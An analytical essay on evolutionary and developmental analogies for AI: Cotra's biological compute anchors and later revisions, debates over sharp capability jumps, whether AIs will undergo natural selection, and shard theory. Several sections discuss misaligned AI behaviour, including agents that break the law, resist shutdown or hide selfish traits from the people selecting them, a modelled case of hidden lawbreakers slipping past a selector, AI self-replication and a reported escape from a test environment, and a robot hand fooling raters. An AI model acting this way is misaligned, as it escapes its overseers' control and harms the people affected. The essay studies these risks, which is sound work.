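In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to use biology to estimate when a developer could afford enough computation to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Human brains show that some amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence, so she estimated how much it took to produce those brains. She warned in her post *Draft report on AI timelines* that the specific numbers were still very much in flux.

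Her estimates start with the speed of the brain, for which she used a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Neurons don't do arithmetic, so Carlsmith asked how many arithmetic operations a computer with the right software would need per second to perform the brain's tasks.

One of Carlsmith's methods is to count signals. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, and each carries on average 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of one signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Other methods scale up from the retina, whose function is fairly well understood, or calculate the most computation that physics would allow with the brain's energy supply. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second was enough, and put the chance that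 a computer would need more than 10²¹ at less than 10%.

Someone aged 32 has lived for about 10⁹ seconds. If their brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it has done 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations since birth. Cotra based her "lifetime anchor" on this figure, but she ended up using higher ones, partly because machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

Her evolution anchor counts the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), she assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their contemporaries were alive at any time, and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a worm with some 300 neurons. Over a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, the total comes to about 10⁴¹ operations, which is a few thousand per second for each animal.

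The two totals differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, although each is a defensible estimate of how much computation it took to make a human mind. The lifetime figure leaves out everything evolution had already built into a newborn's brain, while the evolution figure includes an immense amount of computation that contributed nothing to that brain.

Cotra put most of her weight on anchors in between, which assume a network roughly comparable to a brain and use patterns seen in machine learning to estimate how much training it would need. That estimate depends on the *horizon length*, roughly how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A second may be enough when the task is to predict the next few words, but it may take years to judge how well a model runs a research programme. Her genome anchor assumes a long horizon and gives the network only as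 many adjustable connections as there are bytes in human DNA.

| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of one brain | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Network, horizon of days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

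She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of these are much too low. She then projected how fast computation would become cheaper, how much developers' spending would grow, and how much less computation would be needed as methods improved. Her model put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

### Do brains and machines spend computation alike?

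Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the amount of computation a brain uses is a poor basis for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that forecasters overlook this only because they don't know how either a brain or a future AI turns computation into thought.

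A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. A chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another. Sequential steps can imitate parallel ones, but the reverse isn't generally true, so a computer should be able to easily do some tasks that are very hard for a brain.

Yudkowsky's main precedent is a 1988 forecast by Moravec, who used the retina to estimate that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach this speed around 2010 and that human-level AI would follow at about that time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky thinks the computation needed to build a mind falls as people learn more about how to build one. So a forecaster would have to know how that knowledge will grow and how much computation each level of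 it requires, and neither can be learned from biology.

The comparison with energy goes too far, because there is independent evidence that computation matters in AI. Networks trained with more computation have improved in a fairly regular way, whereas nobody has found that a network becomes smarter merely because its chips use more electricity. In Hesse's terms, there is a vertical relation between computation and ability in the target. But this gives no reason to think that an AI needs the same amount of computation as the brain, which was Yudkowsky's point.

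One reply is that the anchors were meant to set limits on the date, and a limit can be useful even if it is far from the true value. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, took this view of the report. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he considers the evolution anchor very conservative because machine learning improves much faster than natural selection, which works by trial and error. If so, 10⁴¹ operations should be more than enough.

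*A concern about the evolutionary anchor* questions whether even 10⁴¹ is a true upper bound, because the figure covers the animals' brains but not their surroundings. Evolution took place in a world that already existed, but a developer who copied it would have to use computation to simulate one. The selection effect is a further problem, because if evolution succeeded on Earth only after failing on a vast number of other planets, a developer might have to repeat the process many times.

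### The anchors beside later training runs

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in 2023) and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (released in 2025). These are about 20 and 500 times the 10²⁴ operations that a brain performs in growing up, yet neither model had an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Matching a growing brain's computation is evidently not enough to make a network transformative.

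Whether Grok 4 has passed Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor of 10²⁸ operations depends on whether we account for better methods. Its training used about a twentieth of that number. But her anchors assume the methods of 2020, and better methods achieve more with each operation. If methods became three times as efficient every year, each operation would achieve about 240 times as much after five years, and Grok 4's training would be equivalent to roughly 10²⁹ operations with 2020 methods. That would exceed the adjusted lifetime anchor, but it would still be about a thousand times short of the lowest network anchor and 10¹² times short of the evolution anchor.

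This is modest evidence against the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra had given only 5%. It doesn't support any of the higher anchors, since an AI might become transformative long before its training reaches 10³² operations. Recent systems also do a lot of computation while working out an answer, which training totals leave out.

### What has happened to the forecast since

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits her with foreseeing that growing computation would drive progress and with roughly predicting how much companies would spend on it. But he thinks 2050 is about twenty years too late, and he attributes most of the error to a number that had little to do with biology.

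That number was the rate at which better methods reduce the computation a task requires. Cotra relied mainly on a study that measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, researchers could do it with 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, with halving times of two to three years, and said she had done very little research on the question. Alexander explains that progress is much slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, than on the hardest ones. The actual improvement at the frontier was about threefold a year, while she had assumed about 30% a year.

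Errors in an assumed growth rate compound. Under Cotra's assumptions, the effective amount of computation, which accounts for both the number of operations and how well each is used, would grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and the middle of Cotra's range was roughly 10³⁵, a trillion times more. Growing by a factor of a trillion takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

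Others have made the calculation more carefully. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030.

Alexander also found that the choice of anchors hardly changed the forecast. The high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and using only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same forecast as using the whole set. He isn't sure whether this was good design or luck.

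Alexander's verdict on the model is more favourable than the evidence allows. Researchers have checked how fast computation and methods improve, and the model does well with corrected rates. But nobody has checked its biology-based estimate of how much computation a transformative AI needs, because no such AI existed when Alexander wrote. Yudkowsky objected to exactly this estimate, so the model's success with corrected rates doesn't answer him. The corrected date of 2030 impresses Alexander partly because it agrees with what people in the field now expect, and their expectations may be wrong too.

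### From apes to humans

People also cite evolution in arguments about how abruptly AI will improve. The human and chimpanzee lineages split about six million years ago, which is about 1% of the time since animals first had nervous systems. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chimpanzee's about 28 billion, and the two are built in much the same way. Yet humans have spread across the planet and sent people to the Moon, while chimpanzees live much as their ancestors did. Yudkowsky infers that a small change in a mind's design can make an enormous difference to what it can do, so AI might improve gradually for years and then become far more capable than people within a short time.

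The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has a different explanation. He argues that for most of evolutionary history, selection did little to favour the abilities that make humans so powerful, because being slightly better at using tools or learning from others may hardly have affected how many offspring an animal had. Once these abilities did make a difference, they improved steadily. Their improvement looks sudden only in comparison with the hundreds of millions of years when selection mostly favoured other things. AI developers have been trying to make their systems useful all along, so Christiano doesn't expect a similar change in what AI development favours.

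This weakens the human–ape comparison, but there is little evidence about when selection for these abilities became strong or how strong it was. Human success may also have depended less on individual intelligence than on the ability to learn from one another.

Nate Soares used human history to support a more specific prediction in 2022, which he called the *sharp left turn*. He argued that an AI's abilities will at some point extend rapidly to many new fields, but the training that made it safe will not. Similarly, the general skills humans evolved for surviving on the savannah also worked for physics and engineering, but our desires didn't move any closer to what selection had favoured. Soares also gave a reason that doesn't depend on the human case. Mistaken beliefs lead to failures that expose them, as when a rocket designed with bad physics crashes, but an AI can competently pursue a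 goal its developers didn't intend without any such failure to correct it.

### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope accepts that human abilities rose suddenly by evolutionary standards, but thinks the cause has no counterpart in AI training. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans pass some of it on through teaching, imitation and eventually writing.

Pope estimates how much difference this makes. He assumes conservatively that a brain makes two small adjustments, or updates, every second, and that a generation lasts 20 years, which is about 630 million seconds:

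2 × 630 million ≈ 1.26 billion updates per generation

Genetic evolution takes a single step in the same time. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn is passed on, culture preserves the equivalent of about 126,000 updates for each genetic step. Pope therefore concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

On this account, brains had been learning quickly for hundreds of millions of years, but what each animal learned was lost when it died. Culture let humans pass on what they learned, so knowledge began to accumulate at closer to the speed at which brains learn. The human brain didn't have to improve suddenly for this to happen.

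To reproduce this with AI, a developer would have to search slowly through designs for learners, give each learner about a billion updates per search step, and delete it before the next step. Nobody would do this, because it wastes almost all of the computation. Developers put most of their computation into one large training run and keep the result. Researchers have experimented with training that has an inner and an outer loop. In one well-known method, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one, but later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop.

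Developers usually train each new model from scratch, which is a little like an animal's learning being lost when it dies. But a new model typically uses several times as much computation as the one before, so reusing the old model's training would save only a fraction of that computation. Pope sees no untapped billionfold gain that an AI could suddenly make.

He doesn't rule out very fast progress, since AIs could contribute more and more to AI research or gather new training data for themselves. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and easier to study because researchers can already experiment with early forms of them. He also rejects the second half of Soares's prediction, that safety training will fail when abilities jump. He checked eight methods of making models behave well against eleven recent technical advances, and expected no disastrous conflict between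 any method and any advance. For example, he expected training on human preferences to keep working after developers found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

Pope therefore claims a critical disanalogy. If he is right, the human case gives us no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI, even if the two look similar in other ways.

### Answers to Pope

Pope's figure of 100,000 isn't a measurement. It compares updates in a brain with genetic steps across a whole population, which are different things, and it uses a fraction of surviving learning that he chose only for illustration. But the conclusion that culture is faster doesn't depend much on that fraction. If an update counts for as much as a genetic step, culture is faster as long as more than about a billionth of what is learned survives.

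It is harder to explain why only humans advanced so quickly. Crows pass on ways of using tools, as Shulman and Bostrom mention, so having some culture isn't enough. Something about human ancestors must have let knowledge build up over generations, and the difference may well have been a modest change in the brain. If so, the human–ape comparison still shows that a small improvement can cross a threshold with very large consequences. Pope explains why the consequences were so large for humans, but this doesn't rule out a different threshold in AI.

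AI may also waste some of what it learns. A widely used model works through an enormous number of problems, but it retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless its developers give it a memory or use the records for further training. If copies of a model could keep and share everything they worked out, they would have something like culture. The gain would probably be smaller than it was for our ancestors, who started with almost nothing, because a language model has already been trained on much of what humans have written. It is unclear how much smaller, and Pope's calculation doesn't settle it because it counts only what brains learn.

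The evidence about safety methods is also weaker than it looks, because the advances on Pope's list mostly made training more efficient or more reliable. Such improvements don't test what happens when an AI becomes able to do things its overseers can't follow, which was Soares's worry. Knowing that safety methods survive ordinary progress is still useful, because advocates of the sharp left turn now have to explain what will be different about future progress.

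### Measured progress up to 2026

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests of AI systems into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024 (Epoch AI, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*). GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026 (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*).

Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year, so there has been little further acceleration. Alexander describes a similar change around 2024 in the length of tasks AI can complete, and links it to models that use more computation to work out an answer.

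Pope's view fits these numbers better so far. A new way of using computation nearly doubled the rate of progress, while Pope estimates that culture sped up the growth of human abilities about 100,000-fold. Christiano's view also fits, since he expected fairly continuous progress from developers who had always aimed to make AI useful.

But we should also expect a steady rise before a sharp left turn. Somebody who had measured our ancestors' brains over several million years would have recorded fairly gradual growth, with little sign of the changes culture would later bring. The index also has no natural unit, so a gain of 17 points may correspond to a small or a very large change in what AI can do in the world. And because it measures only abilities, it isn't evidence about whether safety training keeps up with them.

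Future results could help show which of the two views is right. If developers let copies of a model keep and share what they learn, and its abilities then rise far above the trend without much more training, Pope will have been wrong that AI has no such bottleneck. If AIs come to do most AI research, and the methods that keep them safe still work as their abilities rise, Soares's prediction will look much less likely.

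## When the claim is that AIs will themselves evolve

Pope and Soares both draw conclusions about AI from human evolution. Other writers make a different claim, that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection. If so, AIs would be an *instance* of evolution, as finches and bacteria are, rather than something that resembles it.

A critic can attack the analogy "AI training is like evolution" by finding a critical feature that training lacks. That criticism doesn't affect the claim "AIs will undergo natural selection", which is about which systems people keep, copy and imitate, however they were trained. The claim is true if AIs meet the conditions under which natural selection happens anywhere, even though they have no DNA, bodies or parents. Bartha doubted that people who argue from human evolution to AI have an established law that covers both, but this claim rests on one, the principle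 of natural selection.

### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation). Some kinds survive and reproduce more than others (differential success). Offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect survival and reproduction (inheritance).

An equation that George Price published in the same year shows why all three are necessary:

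change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is the strength of some trait in an individual, *w* is the number of copies that individual leaves, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is the difference in *z* between the copies and the original. The first term measures selection. It is zero if every individual has the same *z*, or if *z* makes no difference to copying. The second term measures changes during copying. If the copies don't resemble the original at all, this term cancels the effect of selection.

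### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competing AIs will meet all three conditions. Companies, armies and private users want different things from AI, so there will be many varieties. Developers build new systems from old ones and reuse designs and data, which is enough for inheritance. Customers will adopt some systems more than others, and competitors will imitate the successful ones. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers, where Chrome was so successful that Microsoft eventually gave up Internet Explorer for a browser based on the same technology.

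The more contentious part of the argument is which traits will spread. Hendrycks calls a trait selfish if it helps its bearer propagate, often at the expense of others, whether or not the bearer intends this. He imagines one company that tells its agents never to break the law and another that tells them not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents can do everything the first's can, and can sometimes also profit from a crime. They will tend to do better, so more companies will use agents like them. Agents that persuade people not to switch them off will have a similar advantage.

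He thinks this would happen quickly, because AIs could go through many generations within one human generation. He also expects it to happen even if some developers made altruistic AIs, since others would make less altruistic ones that outcompeted them.

### A 10% advantage

Suppose 1% of a population of AI agents are willing to break the law, and in each round users make 10% more copies of these agents than of the law-abiding ones. After *n* rounds, the lawbreakers' share is:

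share = 0.01 × 1.1ⁿ / (0.01 × 1.1ⁿ + 0.99)

After 50 rounds, 1.1ⁿ is about 117 and the share is 54%. After 100 rounds, the share is 99.3%, although no user may have wanted a population of lawbreakers.

Now suppose a human selector finds and deletes a fraction *r* of the lawbreakers in each round. Their relative growth per round then falls from 1.1 to 1.1 × (1 − *r*).

| Lawbreakers removed each round | Share after 50 rounds | Share after 100 rounds |
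|---|---|---|
| none | 54% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 8% | 45% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.002% | almost zero |

To prevent the takeover, a selector must remove more than about 9% of lawbreakers, or one in eleven. Removing fewer only delays it. The population meets Lewontin's conditions in every row of the table, so we can't tell from those conditions which agents will win.

### Who does the selecting

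This is the main objection that the philosophers Boudry and Friederich make in *The Selfish Machine?*, their reply to Hendrycks in *Philosophical Studies*. They accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions. But dog breeding satisfies them too, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because breeders kill aggressive dogs or keep them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts with this broad definition of natural selection and then draws conclusions that hold only for *blind* selection, where nobody is choosing.

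They also think AI development is far from a typical case of Darwinian evolution. Engineers can make large, deliberate changes, whereas mutations are mostly small and undirected. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so the lines of descent become tangled. But the most important difference is that people choose which systems to keep.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider today's AIs domesticated, because GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and letting them compete. They add that domesticated AIs aren't necessarily safe. An army could select AIs for being lethal, as some breeders have selected dogs for being vicious.

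Their reply shows that Hendrycks needs a further premise, that selfishness is what will get AIs copied. He supports it partly by analogy again, citing animals such as lions that kill the cubs of rival males. He also claims that competition will lead companies to prefer selfish AIs, and this argument doesn't depend on animals.

*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) answers the claim about competition with the history of aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. Boudry expects AI customers to want safe products too, and even hostile governments to avoid weapons that might turn on their makers. But a plane crash is public and kills the airline's own customers, while an AI agent that quietly breaks the law for a customer may benefit that customer and harm somebody else. The aviation analogy is therefore a good reply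 to the idea that competition always makes products dangerous, but not to Hendrycks's example.

### How far breeding can be trusted

Breeders have changed dogs greatly, but Boudry acknowledges that dogs still sometimes bite and resist going to the vet. Cattle, sheep and pigs still struggle when in danger, even after thousands of years of domestication. These results are discouraging if breeding is the model for AI safety, because developers want AIs that never resist being switched off.

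On the other hand, breeders had to work against instincts that wild animals already had. AI has no wild ancestors, so developers may not have to remove an instinct for self-preservation. A model might still acquire something similar in another way, for example from human writing.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They think even breeder scenarios are riskier than breeding animals. Farmers select cows for milk, but developers select AIs for greater cognitive ability, which, as the paper points out, is what allows humans to control other species (quoted in Boudry, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*).

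Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This is a fair counterexample to the idea that ability alone produces a desire to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so the example is weak evidence about agents that write code and use the internet. A reader commenting on Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, brought up a more relevant case from July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. That incident was a failure of control, but it doesn't show that selection had made the agents selfish.

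### Can breeders see what they are selecting?

Dog breeders can select only for traits they can observe. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will increasingly have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour too, and that tests may then miss rare but catastrophic failures. A failure that occurs once in a million uses has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a thousand tests. Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders worked this way for millennia without understanding genetics.

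Breeders could manage despite such ignorance because a dog that bites usually harms one person, and the bite reveals the problem. The same approach is much less reassuring for AI if the first visible failure could be a disaster. An AI, unlike a dog, might also know what it is being selected for.

Suppose the selector in the earlier example removes 20% of the lawbreakers it recognises in each round, but one lawbreaker in a hundred has an inherited trait that makes it look law-abiding. These hidden lawbreakers start as 0.01% of the population and still have their 10% advantage. They make up 1.2% of the population after 50 rounds and 58% after 100, while the recognisable lawbreakers have practically disappeared. The selector would appear to be succeeding for most of that time.

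Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that hides its selfish motives from its breeders, and reply that this example assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They are right that selection hasn't produced the motives in that case. But training might produce unintended goals in other ways, as the argument about proxies suggests, and selection could then favour the AIs that hide them best. They set such cases aside as non-Darwinian unless the selfishness builds up over many generations. That is reasonable in a reply to Hendrycks, but AIs that hid unintended goals would still be dangerous.

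Breeders can also select by the wrong criterion. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models lineages whose members choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation. If the first action succeeds with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction *p* of its members choose it. Agents in the model can also generate several variants of themselves and keep the one that an evaluator scores highest. If the evaluator has the wrong target, generating more variants makes the agents reach the wrong behaviour sooner, even though their measured performance keeps improving. For example, when *p* is 0.7, a lineage that settles on a fraction of 0.5 leaves about 8% fewer descendants per generation than it could have. In this model, natural selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but perhaps only slowly.

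### Do present systems meet the conditions?

The answer depends on which population we mean, and on what decides which of its members people or machines copy.

| Population | Variation | Inheritance | What decides who is copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive commercial models | Mostly deliberate changes | Reused designs, data and methods | Developers and customers |
| Open models that users modify | Users' changes | Copied connection strengths | Many users with different aims |
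| Exact copies of one model | None | Complete | Whatever lets a copy keep running |

The last row matters because reports of AIs copying themselves can be mistaken for reports of evolution. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and a 2026 study in which they did so by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. But selection needs variation, and perfect copies don't provide any. Müller and colleagues agree that this self-copying isn't a result of evolution, but they think it makes a transition to uncontrolled evolution possible.

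*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested all three conditions on very small language models. Each model writes a program that trains a new model to write the same program. Because a model picks each character partly at random, it sometimes makes mistakes, and its offspring inherit those that don't break the program. Hintze started with a model that copied itself exactly only 5.5% of the time, and let 100 of its descendants compete, each with the same amount of computing. After 16 generations, 92% of the offspring were exact copies, mainly because of two mutations that had spread through the whole population.

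These models therefore evolved by natural selection, at least inside an environment built for the purpose. Other runs showed how much the outcome depends on the selection criterion. When Hintze chose parents only for their speed of replication, a mutant that hardly trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population died out in the next generation. In another lineage, the program carried 100 facts that had no effect on selection. After 300 steps, 26 of them had mutated and the model could answer only 84 of the 100 questions about them. A breeder who stops selecting for a trait may likewise lose it if copying introduces errors.

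These models are far from a wild population of capable AIs. The largest had about 1.2 million connections, and Hintze judges that reproducing by teaching offspring is not yet technically or economically feasible for a large model. Selection also reduced copying errors, and a model that eliminated them would stop evolving.

Researchers have also built larger systems that vary and select AI agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), agents rewrite their own code, and those that do well become parents of further versions. Müller and colleagues think such methods are moving closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that success depends mainly on coding tests that people chose, so humans are still the breeders. He is right that people set the criterion, but Lo and Zhao's model shows that it may still not match what they want.

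Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are the hardest case to classify. Müller and colleagues compare them to an ecology, because so many people decide which versions spread. Boudry compares them to medieval crops and dogs, which also had thousands of breeders, and expects people's different aims to pull AIs in different directions. That will prevent a common trend only if no trait serves most of those aims. A willingness to ignore restrictions, for example, might be useful to many users who want different things.

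The difference between breeding and blind selection is thus one of degree. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a measurable threshold for when a system is evolvable enough to require controls. Lewontin's conditions suggest what to measure, including how often copies differ, whether later copies keep the differences, and how much of the copying happens without human approval.

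### If AIs escape their breeders

Both sides agree that blind selection among capable AIs would be dangerous. Animals that escape human control and breed on their own become feral, and Boudry thinks some AIs will probably do the same one day, by accident or because somebody releases them. He also accepts a warning from Müller and colleagues that imperfect attempts to destroy such AIs would favour those best at evading destruction, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. This follows from how selection works in general, provided that the AIs vary and pass on the traits that help them survive.

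Boudry's reasons for expecting humanity to survive are analogies. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and decades of conflict between computer viruses and antivirus software haven't led to a catastrophe. But a parasite often depends on its host to survive, while a feral AI might need only computers and electricity. And most computer viruses don't evolve, because their copies don't vary. Boudry mentions one exception, which is that early humans drove several large animal species to extinction. He thinks feral AIs would be different because they would have to compete with domesticated AIs that are still on our side. That may be true, but it depends on how well people have bred the domesticated ones.

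## The brain and human upbringing as guides to AI values

Some researchers think human upbringing, which changes one individual, is a better guide to what an AI will value than breeding, which changes a population over many generations. A brain learns by adjusting connections in many small steps, as gradient descent does. The results are also more encouraging than those of natural selection, since most people grow up with values that let others live safely alongside them, although nobody wrote those values into their brains.

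In the essay series *Shard Theory*, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) argue that humans are the only general intelligence we know of that develops values humans can live with, so anyone who wants to know how such values form should look at how people acquire them. The theory, which Pope discussed on the podcast AXRP (2023), focuses on what AI training and a person's lifetime of learning have in common.

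### How experience could build values

Shard theory starts from the premise that genes can't specify wiring that attaches a reward directly to a learned concept. A person's concept of death, or of a friend, forms through experience, and its exact place in the brain probably varies from person to person. Engineers struggle to find the concept of a tree in a trained network for much the same reason. Genes can, however, specify simpler circuits, such as one that responds to sugar on the tongue.

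Values then develop from what those circuits reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward circuitry, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then come more readily in similar situations. After many such events, the person has a *shard*, an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts.

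A person has many shards, and they compete in something like an auction. When a child sees a carton of juice, the juice shard bids for plans that end in drinking the juice, while another shard may bid for plans that keep a parent happy. The theory can explain why people turn down heroin despite the reward. They judge the plan to take it by the values they already have, and addiction would conflict with most of those values.

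On this view, reward strengthens whatever computation came just before it, and a system doesn't automatically come to want the reward itself. When a model gets a high score for an honest answer, training strengthens whichever habit produced the answer, whether that was keeping track of what is true or guessing what the rater would like to hear. Developers who accept the theory should therefore care about why a model behaved well, as parents care about why a child says sorry.

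Turner also thinks that human values are fairly robust to changes in the reward system. Blind people lack the rewards that depend on sight, such as seeing a smile, yet they don't seem to care less about others. This is encouraging for anyone who can't design a perfect reward. But blind people still get rewards from voices, touch and company, so the example shows only that people can do without one of several overlapping sources of reward.

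The theory does not easily explain heredity. Twin studies find that political attitudes are partly heritable, although no gene can contain the idea of a political party. Turner replies that genes may affect how parts of the brain learn, and that mathematical ability is probably heritable in the same indirect way. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compared the theory with research on human learning and found that it fits conditioning well but leaves out top-down influences. For example, someone who reads an argument against eating meat may change their diet at once, without ever having been rewarded for doing so. The original essays also don't define a shard precisely enough to count the shards in a brain or a network, which makes the theory hard to refute.

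### Raising an AI with better tools

Pope and Nora Belrose turned the comparison into a case for optimism in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Their argument about upbringing has four steps:

1. Parents can't inspect or edit a child's brain. They have to shape it from outside, with role models and with rewards and punishments that suit the child's inborn drives.
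2. These crude methods work surprisingly well. Most people absorb the values of their culture and treat others decently, although many are selfish when they can get away with it.
3. Developers have much finer control over an AI. They can see every connection strength, calculate which changes would produce the behaviour they want, choose everything the model reads, and repeat an experiment after resetting the model's memory.
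4. Developers should therefore be able to instil good values more reliably than parents can.

They also expect training to remove secret plans. If a model were planning to kill its developers, the part of the network that did the planning would contribute nothing to its score, so gradient descent would gradually repurpose those connections for computation that raises the score.

This argument works only if the second step is true because of the first. If children turn out well mainly for some other reason, their success is weak evidence of what better tools for upbringing would achieve. The argument doesn't require an AI to resemble a child in every way.

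### What parents contribute

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motives, disputes this link in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He separates two explanations that Pope and Belrose's essay combines. The first is that humans have inborn drives that make them want company, fit in and imitate people they admire. The second is that parents and society shape children into kind adults. Byrnes mostly accepts the first. To him, crediting parents with their children's kindness is almost as absurd as crediting them with their children's four-chambered hearts. He grants that parents can do great damage, for instance by starving or isolating a child.

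Byrnes probably understates the role of upbringing. Heredity can explain why one person is kinder than another in the same society, but it can't explain why different societies consider different things kind, just as it can't explain why some children speak Finnish. Upbringing must supply much of the content of a child's values. But the child must already be disposed to absorb that content, which is enough to support Byrnes's objection. Parents succeed with a learner that already cares what other people think of it, and an untrained network has no such disposition.

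Byrnes estimates that the drives behind compassion would take perhaps a few hundred lines of code, but nobody knows how to write that code. Until someone does, the simplicity of human drives, which Belrose and Pope find reassuring, doesn't help developers. Rewarding a model for responses that people like doesn't copy those drives. The drive behind laughter, for example, probably involves hormones and poorly understood signals deep in the brain, whereas raters can only pass on an adult's sense of humour. Byrnes adds that such training may still capture adults' preferences well. That would be a good argument for optimism, but it wouldn't rest on an analogy with how children develop.

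The third step also has problems. Developers can see all of a model's connection strengths, but *quick takes on ai is easy to control* points out that there is a huge gap between having them and understanding them. Byrnes thinks it could take decades to explain satisfactorily why a model wrote "apple" and not "banana". By contrast, the designers of an aeroplane that pitches to the left could probably quickly explain why.

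Children also grow up among people who are at least as strong and perceptive as they are. Their lies often fail, and people who cheat their neighbours lose friends. One reply is that other people's power shapes a child only through the rewards in the child's brain, and developers control an AI's rewards more completely than any parent controls a child's. But developers can reward the wrong behaviour if they misjudge what an AI has done. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object because raters mistook this for grasping and rewarded it. Parents can usually tell whether a child has tidied its room, but developers may lose the equivalent ability as AIs take on work that people can't easily check.

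### An AI built more like a brain

Belrose and Pope's argument assumes that future AIs will learn much as present language models do. Byrnes expects the most powerful ones to learn more like brains. In his version, one part of the system predicts how well things are going and another chooses what to do. The first part learns from its own surprises:

error = reward now + value predicted for what comes next − value predicted before

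A positive error means things turned out better than the system predicted, so the system raises its estimate for similar situations. This method, *temporal-difference learning*, needs only a single number at each moment, whereas gradient descent in a language model calculates a separate correction for every connection.

| | A brain, or an AI built like one | A present language model |
|---|---|---|
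| Imitation | Copies others when it wants to | Produces the text it expects, as a direct result of pretraining |
| Expecting and wanting | Separate parts of the design | No built-in distinction |
| Thinking | Changes the connections | Leaves the connections as they were |
| Repeating an experiment | The first attempt has already changed the subject | Developers can restore the same starting point |

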